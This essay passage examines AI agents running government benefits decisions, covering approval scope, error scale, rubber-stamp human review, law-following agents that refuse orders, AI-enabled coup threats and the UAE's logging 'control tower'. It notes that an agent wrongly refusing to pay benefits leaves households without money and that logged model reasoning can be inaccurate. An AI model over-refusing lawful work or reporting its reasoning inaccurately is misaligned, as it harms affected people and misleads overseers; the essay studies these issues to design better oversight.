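The same employment department had developed the new law and was responsible for the policy that the software applied. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department's policy and operational teams had consulted each other too little while the amendment was being written. The department was also slow to act after the mistake was discovered. It paused cancellations under the changed provision in July 2024, but didn't pause them under a related provision until late September, and another 45 people lost their payments automatically in the meantime.

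A clerk following an old instruction may hear from a colleague or the news that the law has changed, but software keeps the instruction until someone edits it. An approval therefore needs an end date or a person responsible for checking whether it still applies. An end date would not have been enough here unless it came before the change in the law.

### Thousands of approved acts at once

Approving each act doesn't amount to approving all of them together. A council might approve a street party in any road whose residents ask for one. If every road in town asks for the same Saturday, each closure is within the rule, but the council never approved closing them all at once.

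The manager who pictured a few dozen suspensions a week may have accepted that one in fifty would be a mistake. At 50 suspensions a week, that is one household, and someone can phone them. At 4,000 in a night, it is 80. If a quarter of those claimants appeal and the tribunal can hear 50 cases a week, the last of them waits 20 weeks for a hearing. The manager may have relied on quick appeals when approving the rule. So many suspensions remove that safeguard, even though nobody has changed the rule or the right to appeal.

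Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that a caseworker's mistake harms one person, while an AI agent's can affect thousands before anyone notices. This slightly overstates the difference, because a caseworker who misunderstands a rule repeats the mistake in every file. But a caseworker handles fewer files than an agent can in the same time.

Approvals by different offices can also combine. Suppose a housing office has its own AI agent, with an approved rule to stop rent support when another benefit stops. A mistyped postcode could then stop the claimant's living support on Monday and her rent support on Tuesday. Each office can show that its action matched its rule, but neither approved leaving her without support for both living costs and rent.

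Individual appeals are poorly suited to harms of this kind. Carney argues that Australia's reforms since Robodebt have restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but neglected systemic harm. A claimant can get her own suspension reversed, but a tribunal that looks at one case has little reason to ask why there are 3,999 others. An approval can partly address this problem by covering the number of actions as well as each individual act, as HMRC did when it limited new Child Benefit cases to 50 a week.

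### Where the premises hold

The premises about authority, proper approval and coverage are plausible for the pension rise. Parliament has authority over pensions, it voted on the actual percentage, and the statute fixes the result for each person and for the whole country. The premises are also plausible for renewing a parking permit when the council's register contains every condition, provided that the rule is current and the register is accurate. Routine cases like these make up a large part of what public offices do.

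The premises also hold, for a different reason, when the person who approves an action is the one it affects. Someone who asks an AI agent to buy her a train ticket for under €40 has authority over her own money and knows what she asked for. She can even give it a vague goal, such as planning a nice weekend, because she bears most of the consequences if it guesses wrongly. The argument weakens as more of the effects fall on others, such as a hotel that has to handle her cancelled booking.

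At the benefits office, the answer varies among suspensions made on the same night. For most of the 4,000, the two databases plainly hold different addresses, and the approval covers these suspensions if the statute allows suspension on that ground and the manager accepted the likely numbers. Where the AI agent had to decide whether two spellings meant the same home, it applied a rule that nobody had approved. If the statute requires evidence that someone has moved, the premise about authority fails for all 4,000, as it did for Robodebt.

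The manager may have authority over overpayments and may have properly given a broad instruction to reduce them, but that instruction doesn't cover any particular suspension until someone decides which suspensions are an acceptable way to reach the goal. If the AI agent makes that decision, the office can't cite the manager's approval as the source of the decision's legitimacy.

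## What human checks contribute and what could replace them

The premise still to test is that it makes no difference who or what carries out an approved action. This seems true of the 3% pension rise, where a clerk would make occasional mistakes and add nothing useful. But a clerk handling the 4,000 suspensions might have added a lot. Whether software can make the same contribution depends on what the clerk was there to do.

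### What a clerk might have added

Before stopping the claimant's money, a clerk might have noticed that the two postcodes differed by one letter and phoned to ask. Checks like this mainly lower the error rate. They don't generally change the legal status of a suspension, because a decision based on a mistaken fact can still be valid and usually stands until someone appeals. But skipping a check can make the suspension invalid if the statute requires an inquiry first, or allows suspension only when an officer is satisfied that the claimant has moved.

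A clerk might also notice that a case matches a rule's wording but not its purpose. Suppose a claimant spends three months in hospital and one database lists the hospital's address. The two records differ, so the case fits the rule's wording, but both are accurate, and the manager who wrote the rule was thinking of people who had moved. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the legal philosopher Lon Fuller at length. Fuller thought that people who write rules and people who interpret them maintain legality together, with writers relying on interpreters to read the rules sensibly and interpreters relying on writers not to give them senseless tasks.

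An AI agent can do some of this interpreting. It would probably recognise a hospital's address, which a conventional script would not, but it also needs a way to set the case aside. Where the statute gives the office discretion, failing to consider unusual cases can make a decision invalid, as the British Oxygen ruling implies. This failure also affects legitimacy, because a claimant whose circumstances nobody could take into account has grounds for complaint even if the office reached the right result.

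Clerks can refuse orders, such as a minister's unlawful order to suspend everyone who signed a petition against the government. This matters for legitimacy, because people have more reason to accept an office's power if those at the top can't use it for whatever they like. Refusals don't affect validity, since the order is unlawful whether or not anyone obeys it, and they do little to lower the error rate, since such orders are rare.

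When a clerk handles a claim, the claimant has someone to talk to. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that research on human oversight usually centres on the operator who uses the AI system, and argues that the operator's sound judgement isn't all that matters when decisions have serious consequences. Even a clerk with excellent judgement can't help a claimant who can't reach her. Having someone to complain to seldom affects a decision's validity, unless the law gives a right to a hearing, but it does affect legitimacy, because it is how an ordinary person contests a decision.

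Clerks are also slow, which can be useful. Twelve clerks who each handle 40 files a day need more than eight working days to process 4,000 suspensions. By the third day some claimants would have noticed and phoned, and someone might have stopped the rest. At a panel in Dubai covered in Gulf News' *Every federal AI agent will be monitored*, the investor Yalda Aoukar asked what happens when an AI agent makes a decision faster than a person can intervene. Delay reduces errors by letting an office catch a bad rule early. It affects validity where the law requires notice, and legitimacy where it lets people object before they lose the money. Delay also hurts people who are waiting for a permit.

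The premise is therefore false wherever a clerk would have done one of these jobs and nothing has replaced the clerk. But most of the jobs don't need a person at the moment of execution. For example, the office could check the facts beforehand, and someone else could take complaints afterward.

### Power that depends on cooperation

Refusal matters most when the danger comes from whoever gives the orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this requirement by letting a leader replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. When members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building in August 1991, for example, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days, whereas a unit of obedient machines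 might have carried out the attack.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, make a similar argument about a head of state who wants to become a dictator. They consider a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" a significant safeguard against tyranny, both inside government and in the wider economy, where workers can make a coup harder by refusing to work.

However, human staff often go along with unlawful schemes. Robodebt ran for more than four years in a department whose own lawyers had warned about averaging. Staff also refuse lawful orders. In 2015 a county clerk in Kentucky stopped issuing marriage licences because she objected to same-sex marriage, which the US Supreme Court had just made a constitutional right. An automated system that applied the ruling would have served the couples she turned away better.

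I don't think these cases defeat the argument, which depends only on a risk of refusal. A leader who can't tell which officials will refuse has to be careful about what to ask for, and schemes that leaders never propose out of such caution leave no record. The cases do suggest that it matters which posts AI agents take over. Automating parking permits nationwide would hardly help an aspiring dictator, but automating the police, the army or the public payroll might. Davidson and co-authors recommend that governments obtain AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single provider's system controls them all.

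### AI agents that refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to do some of the refusing themselves. A "law-following" AI agent serves its principal but refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would get its principal into trouble. The threat of court or prison can deter a human official from breaking the law but doesn't work on software, so they want refusal built in before the AI agent is deployed.

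Earlier proposals of this kind would have translated a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues instead rely on current models' ability to read statutes in ordinary language, look up changes to the law and perhaps consult a lawyer about hard cases.

In one example, a prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. The warden, annoyed by a disrespectful remark, forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to stop the medicine. The prisoner's lawyer can't call back until the next day, which is too late. This state's law protects it from being sued, but the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably cover the damages.

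Suppose an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing. The prisoner has nobody to sue, because software can't be sued and neither can the medical staff, since the agent deceived them. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bar AI agents from such posts unless they are demonstrably law-following. They take no firm position on banning AI agents from government altogether, but they give reasons to doubt such a ban, including that governments may need trusted AI systems to monitor untrusted ones.

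At least one developer, Anthropic, has adopted part of this idea. In *Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith hope that a model's refusal to help with illegitimate seizures of power can provide the check that soldiers' and officials' refusals used to provide.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods give no strong guarantee that an AI agent will follow the law. Even an agent that perfectly follows its principal's intentions isn't safe, because the principal may intend to break the law.

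*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of difficulties, drawn from a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. Software that never breaks a rule resembles perfect enforcement, which people tend to resent even for laws they support, such as traffic laws. Old rules that officials rarely apply could suddenly be enforced. Someone also has to decide whether the software should follow a statute's wording or its purpose, and that choice would then apply everywhere at once. An AI agent that refuses too often becomes useless. One that has learned to associate men with violent crime might refuse a man's request that it would accept from a woman.

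The participants also disagreed about giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies as the proposal's central innovation. Some thought this would deflect attention from the companies that build the software. Others thought it didn't go far enough, because it is hard to judge fairly whether someone has broken a duty if they have no right to a defence.

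Robodebt shows what the proposal might achieve. An AI agent able to read the statute could have asked how an annual average proved what someone earned in a particular fortnight. A clerk who asked this would have delayed one file, but an AI agent that refused to proceed might have stopped all the notices. But the department could have replied that its lawyers had approved the method, and the AI agent, like a junior clerk, would have had to decide whether to believe it.

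Refusing to act isn't always the cautious choice. If an AI agent that pays benefits to 4,000 households wrongly concludes that a new law forbids the payments and stops making them, those households get nothing.

Some human officials will object to an order and others won't, for many different reasons, and their superiors can't easily change that. Thousands of copies of one model will mostly refuse together or comply together, and whoever controls the training has a great deal of influence over which. Law-following AI agents could therefore make a government more law-abiding in ordinary times, yet still be a weaker barrier than human officials to a leader who controls the training. Buying models from several providers would also reduce this risk somewhat.

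### How often review is nominal

All this assumes that the people in the process pay attention. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). Green argued that such policies function as rubber stamps in practice, according to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026). He was writing about systems that mostly gave advice, before AI agents were widely used.

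More recent experiments have had less uniform results. The European Commission's research centre had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that the professionals followed the advice only 55% of the time, but were just as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not remove the influence of people's existing biases.

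*Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) reports a much higher rate of agreement among recruiters, 90% compared with 55%. The gap suggests that deference depends heavily on the task and how the researchers set it up.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A benefits office could easily create the same extra work by letting officials approve a suspension with one click but asking for a written explanation if they reject it.

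Human review may also be least effective in the cases that need it most. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions that an AI model answered with low confidence, 76 of them incorrectly. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had got right. On those it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and people adopted the wrong answers more often than not.

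These results may overstate the problem for experienced officials. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found overreliance on AI with studies that didn't. Five of the studies that found overreliance had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found none had all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* also mentions child-welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice. However, it adds that oversight fails in many applications, and in the writers' own experiment people did not learn to ignore bad recommendations even after several rounds.

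For AI agents, the best figures come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Nearly all the commands may have been harmless, so Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published these figures to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Neither limitation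 easily explains why the refusal rate fell during a session.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented to them before starting work. A plan needs approval only once and concerns what the user wants, whereas requests to approve commands interrupt the user dozens of times. An office with little staff time for review may use that time better by having someone examine the address rule, with a list of the people it would affect, than click through 4,000 suspensions.

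Experience seems to change how people supervise. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites earlier Anthropic research in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They have moved from approving steps to watching for problems. This works only if someone is watching and can step in before the action takes effect.

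*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, in 11,429 reviews over about seven months. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. The average number of comments per review on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Over the same months, approvals of code written by humans in the same projects went down, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

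One possible innocent explanation is that the AI agents improved during those months. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly and don't claim to have shown what caused the change, but they think habit is the more likely cause because the reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. Even at the end, reviewers approved fewer than half of the submissions straight away, so they were far from approving everything automatically. Programmers may also be more willing to reject code than officials are to reject a recommendation from their own office's system.

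### Review at the end of the chain

Santoro argues that even a diligent reviewer can't bear the accountability that governments assign to them. Before the reviewer sees an output, other people have decided what the system should optimise, which data it uses and how it trades one aim against another. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to the visible outcome without examining these earlier choices.

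He imagines a city that adopts one platform to coordinate traffic, energy, sanitation, policing and budgets. After some early successes, the city lets the platform set its own intermediate goals. Investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that already perform well. The platform sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents, the extra officers record more incidents, and the figures then seem to justify sending even more. An official who reviewed each decision would find no clear error in any of them. When residents complain, they go to their elected representatives, but the choices that produced the result were made during design. *(The politicians may never have seen them.)*

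Some of the errors in such a system are administrative, such as badly chosen data, and a reviewer might catch them. Others are political, because nobody with the authority to do so ever decided how much fairness between neighbourhoods the city should give up for efficiency. A reviewer doesn't have the authority to correct these.

The invented benefits office would have a similar problem if it asked an official to confirm that the two addresses differed in each case. Even a perfectly attentive official would approve nearly all 4,000 suspensions, including that of the claimant with the mistyped postcode, because the official would not be asked about the mistake of treating a mismatch as evidence that someone had moved.

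One reply is that organisations should improve poor human review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to do this. Reviewers can form their own judgement before they see the recommendation, consider a range of options rather than a single answer, and give reasons whether they agree or disagree. Managers can keep workloads low enough for reviewers to think, and audit a sample of agreements to check whether reviewers examined the cases. Yu and colleagues add that organisations could rotate reviewers and recheck long runs of approvals.

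These measures have drawbacks. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites a 2021 experiment in which people who had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to rely on it when they shouldn't, but they preferred and trusted designs without this requirement. Time is an even bigger obstacle. At five minutes a case, 4,000 suspensions take about 333 hours, or roughly nine weeks of one person's work. If eight officials have to finish them in a day, each case gets less than a minute.

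Better review addresses the evidence about inattention, but it doesn't fully answer Santoro's argument, since the reviewer is still comparing cases with a rule that someone else chose. It could do so if reviewers were also free to question the rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two relevant conditions for human control. The system's behaviour must respond to human reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. An official who sees thirty mistyped postcodes in a morning has good reason to change the address rule, but if the official can only reject those cases, the next night's run will produce more.

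Santoro proposes setting limits on the system before it starts. These would define what it may optimise, what data it may use, when it must hand a case to a person, and when falling performance requires a review or a shutdown. This returns the political choices to people who can be held accountable for them. I would still keep some review at the end, because the people who set the limits will have overlooked something, and their omissions usually show up in individual cases.

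### What could stand in for the clerk

Attestations from independent sources can replace some of the fact-checking, and may work better than checks by a tired clerk. But they repeat any errors in their sources, so the office would need one that directly addresses the question at issue, such as a recent reply from the claimant herself.

The office could also separate duties, as the company buying the printing machine did with its countersignature. Banks call the two roles "maker" and "checker". The checker could be another AI agent, but if both use the same model, they may make the same mistake, such as treating "14/2 Mill Rd" as a different home. A second AI agent helps more if it comes from another provider or has different evidence, such as the claimant's recent letters. Separating duties mostly lowers the error rate, but it also adds some legitimacy if the checker answers to someone other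 than the manager who wrote the rule, because that manager then can't act alone.

Sampling makes careful review feasible. Suppose 80 of the 4,000 suspensions are wrong. A random sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of including at least one. If only ten are wrong, perhaps all involving people in hospital, the chance falls to about 22%. Sampling therefore tends to catch a bad rule that affects many claimants but miss a rare injustice. It protects claimants outside the sample only if the office checks the sample before any payments stop and holds the whole batch when it finds too many mistakes.

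Unlike sampling, an appeal to a person lets the claimant bring her own case forward. The person who hears it must be able to restore the payment quickly. The prisoner in O'Keefe and colleagues' example had a lawyer and a legal remedy, but suffered permanent damage to their eyesight because the lawyer couldn't call back until the next day. Appeals also miss people who are too ill, frightened or busy to complain. Chaffer and colleagues propose settling disputes about AI agents through decentralised arbitration that works at machine speed. This might be ideal for a mistyped postcode, where the claimant mainly wants the payment restored quickly, but a claimant who thinks the address rule itself is unfair needs to reach someone who can change it.

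Someone also needs the power to halt the AI agent, which is the nearest replacement for the slowness of clerks. A manager may not notice a problem at three in the morning, so the office could set an automatic limit that halts the run after, say, 100 suspensions until someone has reviewed them. The office should decide in advance what happens during a halt. Here payments should continue, because the office can usually recover an overpayment later, whereas a family that has missed its rent may already be facing eviction. In an office that issues gun licences, the safer default would be to stop issuing them.

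None of these arrangements fully replaces the official who refuses an unlawful order. Separating duties comes closest, provided the second party is independent enough to refuse and the people giving the orders can't replace it.

### The UAE's control tower

The United Arab Emirates is trying to combine several of these safeguards on a national scale. In April 2026 its prime minister announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would run on AI agents within two years, and in May the cabinet approved a framework for the change. Gulf News reports that the government has launched AI agents for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, and plans to train 80,000 federal employees.

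Every federal AI agent has to connect to what the government calls a control tower. According to Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, the tower logs everything an agent does and the reasoning it produces. AI systems and people continuously audit the logs to make sure the agents stay within their intended authority.

The government also decided where not to use AI agents. Al Olama says officials mapped all government services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. In the other 30%, the risk of a mistake was too high, and "we're not even looking at them". He sees more room for autonomous decisions in services such as document renewals. Higher-risk services get stricter oversight, with levels of permission modelled on banks' makers and checkers. He also ruled out letting AI agents make any decision that would affect a person's livelihood.

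That red line would bar the invented benefits office from letting an AI agent suspend payments. But the line may be hard to maintain. A shopkeeper whose trade licence isn't renewed can't open the shop, so even a document renewal can affect a livelihood. Tax audits and procurement can too, depending on how much the AI agents decide and how much they leave to officials. It would help to know who drew up the 30%, and whether a ministry under pressure to reach the 50% target can move a service off the list.

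Keeping people in charge of the riskiest services preserves what those people contribute, at least if their work doesn't turn into a formality. For the services that AI agents take over, the log replaces some contributions much better than others:

| What a clerk might have added | What the log offers instead |
|---|---|
| Checking facts | Auditors can find mistakes afterwards and correct the rule or the data |
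| Noticing cases outside the rule | The details are there if an auditor looks for such cases |
| Refusing an unlawful order | Evidence for a later investigation |
| Someone to complain to | A better-informed official, if the person affected can reach one |
| Delay | Nothing, unless the tower can hold an action before it takes effect |

The log is most useful as a nearly complete record of what an AI agent did, which clerks don't keep of their own work. A supervisor who suspects that an agent has exceeded its authority can look up its actions. Continuous auditing could also catch a bad rule within hours. But neither logging nor auditing stops an action before it takes effect, and Gulf News's account of the tower mentions nothing that would. If 4,000 wrong suspensions take effect overnight, an auditor who discovers them the next morning can prevent only the next batch.

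The logged reasoning is weaker evidence than records of what the AI agent looked up and changed, since a model's explanations can be inaccurate.

A central log also does not limit the people at the top. It lets them confirm that AI agents did as they were told. No government can be sure of this with human staff, and Davidson and co-authors worry about losing that uncertainty. If an order were unlawful, an audit that compares actions with intended authority would find nothing wrong. A court or an audit office with its own access to the logs could also ask whether anyone had the authority to give the order.

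## Who answers for validity

When a claimant asks who is responsible for stopping her payments, she may want to know who will compensate her, who was at fault, or who can show that the office was entitled to stop them. The third question concerns responsibility for validity, which is the duty to make sure that an action has a proper institutional basis and to answer for it if it doesn't.

### Validity, harm and blame

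Suppose again that the benefits office's power to suspend payments expires on 30 June, and that the AI agent suspends 4,000 payments on the night of 1 July. A supervisor notices the next morning and restores them all. The monthly payments go out on the fifth as usual, so nobody loses money and there is nothing to compensate. But the suspensions were invalid, and someone should explain why the software could still make them. Otherwise it may happen again on the night before payments go out.

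Suppose instead that the statute lets the office suspend a payment for up to four weeks whenever two official records disagree, and the office followed every step. After three weeks, the claimant with the mistyped postcode proves that she never moved, and the office pays what it owes her. By then she has missed her rent and paid her landlord a €40 late fee. The suspension was valid even though it harmed her, so whether anyone owes her the €40 depends on the law of liability. In many legal systems, people can get compensation for harm from lawful official acts only in limited circumstances.

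Blame doesn't follow either of these closely. The clerk who mistyped the postcode helped cause the loss but may deserve little blame, since everyone mistypes sometimes. A manager who signs the address rule without reading it deserves some blame even if the rule turns out to be lawful and harmless.

An office can therefore settle one question and leave the others open. If it sends the claimant €40 as a gesture of goodwill, it has dealt with her loss without showing that it had the power to suspend her payment.

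### Accountability to a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a minister or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be punishments, since many ombudsmen can't punish anyone but often get people redress. But if no consequences are possible, Bovens thinks the actor is only providing information.

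By this definition, publishing even a perfect log doesn't make the office accountable, because it doesn't ensure that any particular body will examine the log and judge the office.

Accountability in this sense looks back at what the actor did. Responsibility for validity also includes a duty to check the legal basis beforehand.

Public bodies usually answer to several forums with different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. An audit office might praise the address rule for saving money while a tribunal finds it unlawful. The most important forum for validity is one that can declare the suspension invalid, normally a court or tribunal. An audit office can report that a power was missing, but it generally must leave the consequences to parliament or the courts.

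Forums face the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a policy that an outsider can't tell who did what. Some leave before their ideas take effect, and their successors follow practices that nobody remembers choosing. Bovens describes the result as a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that complex software makes it even harder to reconstruct what happened.

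Bovens describes four ways for a forum to assign accountability in an organisation. It can hold the organisation itself to account, as courts often do, without finding out which official did what. It can start with the person at the top, who takes the blame in public and then questions subordinates. It can treat every member as answerable for the whole, which is rarely fair except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person's contribution, as a medical tribunal judges a doctor.

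Bovens considers judging individuals the most morally adequate approach to sanctions. But it would be a poor way to settle validity, because the claimant would have to find out which employee made the mistake before she could learn whether her suspension stands. She would not have to do this if the organisation were held to account.

### The approver and the office

The manager who approved the address rule is an obvious person to ask, and may be the only person with any authority who thought about the matter. The manager could have asked what a mismatch between two databases proves, and had good reason to, since a tribunal might later ask the same question.

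But a manager's signature can't give the office a power it lacks, and an approver can't always detect a defect. For example, the proposal that Australian ministers approved for Robodebt did not mention income averaging. The manager may also leave while the AI agent keeps following the instruction for years. It seems fair to ask the manager to answer for what the approval settled, including whether it was meant to cover so many cases, but not for whether the power exists.

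The office that holds the power is much better placed to answer for validity. Albania's Constitutional Court took this view when it held that public bodies remain responsible for what they do through AI. The office can also repair an invalid act, by withdrawing the suspension or retaking the decision properly, and it remains after the manager leaves.

But "the office" is no one in particular, so a ruling against it may not cost anyone who works there a day's pay, and any compensation comes out of taxes that claimants also pay. Australia's government could lose one tribunal case after another and keep averaging incomes. This is a good reason to make named people inside the office answer to it for their part of the work, but not to make the claimant find them.

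### The deployer and the policy's author

The office may not run the AI agent itself. A private contractor could run it, or a central IT agency could run one agent for twenty benefits offices. Artzt and deVadoss argue that an organisation's legal duties should follow from its choice to let an AI agent act without prior human review. When several organisations are involved, they argue, those organisations should explicitly divide the responsibility beforehand so that courts don't have to work it out after something goes wrong.

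This is persuasive about harm, and also about evidence. Whoever runs the agent controls its passwords, keeps its logs and can switch it off. But running the software doesn't give the IT agency the power to suspend a benefit. If it loads the wrong rule, it should answer to the benefits office, and the benefits office should answer to the claimant. (A private company that deploys an AI agent is usually bound directly, sometimes through apparent authority.)

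Someone also wrote the rule, quite possibly a policy team whose director signed it. Santoro's argument about choices made early in a system's design points to these people, because they decided that a mismatch shows a move. They should be able to show what evidence they had for that.

However, the people who draft a rule usually have no power to adopt it. If they had to answer for its validity, the director could blame them for the director's own decision. Lawyers and analysts might also become reluctant to put doubts in writing, and the written warnings about Robodebt were among the best evidence of what had gone wrong.

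### Those who supply facts and models

The organisations that maintain the two databases know best how reliable their records are. If one of them signs a statement that its records contain a certain postcode, it should answer for the accuracy of that statement and for correcting the postcode when the claimant reports a mistake.

It is hard to make them answer for more than that. An address collected for sending out library cards may be good enough for that purpose, but the library can't foresee that another office will treat a typing error as a sign that someone has moved. HMRC, not the airlines, treated bookings as evidence that families had left the country. A source that had to answer for every use of its records would probably stop sharing them.

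The developer of the AI model may know things that nobody else does. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, imagine a hedge fund whose trading program depends on another company's language model. The supplier upgrades the model and the fund's returns change, but no alarm goes off, because no single part of the system is broken. In their informal LinkedIn poll of self-selected finance professionals, 88% reported having no working governance framework for AI agents.

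Something similar could happen at the benefits office. After an update, the AI agent might start treating "14/2 Mill Rd" as a different home, even though the office had changed nothing. The developer could have tested for this and warned its customers, and it may owe compensation if the product was defective. But the developer holds no public power, and it may sell the same model to private businesses. The office should insist on notice of updates and test each new version on addresses it has already checked.

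### The nearest human

In practice, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person ends up protecting the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running.

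Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to singling them out when designers, managers and regulators had shaped what they could see and do.

An official who spends a minute confirming each suspension is in a similar position. The official's initials would be next to all 4,000, but the official didn't choose the rule, the databases or the time limit. Artzt and deVadoss argue that oversight is meaningful only if the person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. This is also a sensible test for deciding whom to blame.

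### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. Responsibility requires control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions pass control from the manufacturer to the user. For example, the user is responsible if a candle burns a house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

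A machine that learns while it operates upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift in an office tower adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias points out that society already accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, and spreads their cost through taxes and insurance.

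Matthias rejects having an expert verify each result as a general solution, although it would restore control. A system that diagnoses lung cancer, for example, is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and it would be unnecessary if an expert could check every case.

One reply is that people can be responsible for choosing an unpredictable machine. Matthias partly anticipates this, noting that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling such lifts without a proper warning. But responsibility for taking a risk is weaker than responsibility for a particular result. A manager who reasonably accepts that 2% of suspensions will be mistaken does not wrong one of those claimants in the same way as a manager who singles her out.

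Another reply is that the law often assigns responsibility without control. An employer may have to pay for a driver's carelessness even if it trained and supervised the driver well. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is, because a legislature can decide who pays without deciding that anyone deserves blame.

Many of today's AI agents also run on models that don't change while in use. This narrows the problem but doesn't remove it, because the agents' behaviour still depends on what they come across and is therefore hard to predict.

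The gap matters much less for validity, because validity doesn't depend on fault. If the office had no power to suspend the payment, the suspension is invalid however unpredictable the AI agent was, and the office must put it right. It may be fair to say that nobody is to blame, but if nobody had to answer for validity, an office could use public power without anyone having to show that the power existed.

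### Could the AI agent answer for itself?

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compares AI systems with companies and other organised groups. Both can pursue goals and affect the world without being human, and we already hold companies responsible for what they do. List tentatively argues that, under certain conditions, some AI systems could also qualify as responsible moral agents with limited rights and legal personhood. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents, some arrangement transfers the liability to someone else, or both.

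The comparison shows that an entity doesn't have to be human to be legally responsible. But a company has assets that a court can seize and directors whom shareholders can dismiss, and an AI agent currently has neither. It is also unclear what a court would be judging, since the same model may run in thousands of copies and its developer may replace it next month. Giving an agent legal personhood without assets could leave a claimant able to sue it but unable to collect any money.

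List's condition about transferring liability addresses who pays. Legal personhood and good insurance would not give an AI agent the power to suspend a benefit. Companies are also legal persons, and they can't suspend benefits unless a law allows it. The office would still have to show where the agent's power came from.

### Must the chain end in a human?

Engin and colleagues hold that a chain of authorisation must end in a human, although they leave open whether people judge better than machines. They see authorisation as a relationship between humans, so a chain that ends in software "has not been traced to anyone". Having one AI system review another therefore lengthens the chain without bringing it closer to someone who can bear responsibility.

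This is right about accountability as Bovens defines it. A second AI agent might usefully catch many mistaken suspensions, and it could answer a tribunal's questions fluently. But it would face no consequences, and someone at the office would still have to explain why the office had relied on it.

Corporate bodies are harder to fit in because courts fine companies and overrule councils, though neither is human. Engin and colleagues allow for this by writing that accountability requires "a human agent or institution", but in the next sentence they insist that the agent must be human.

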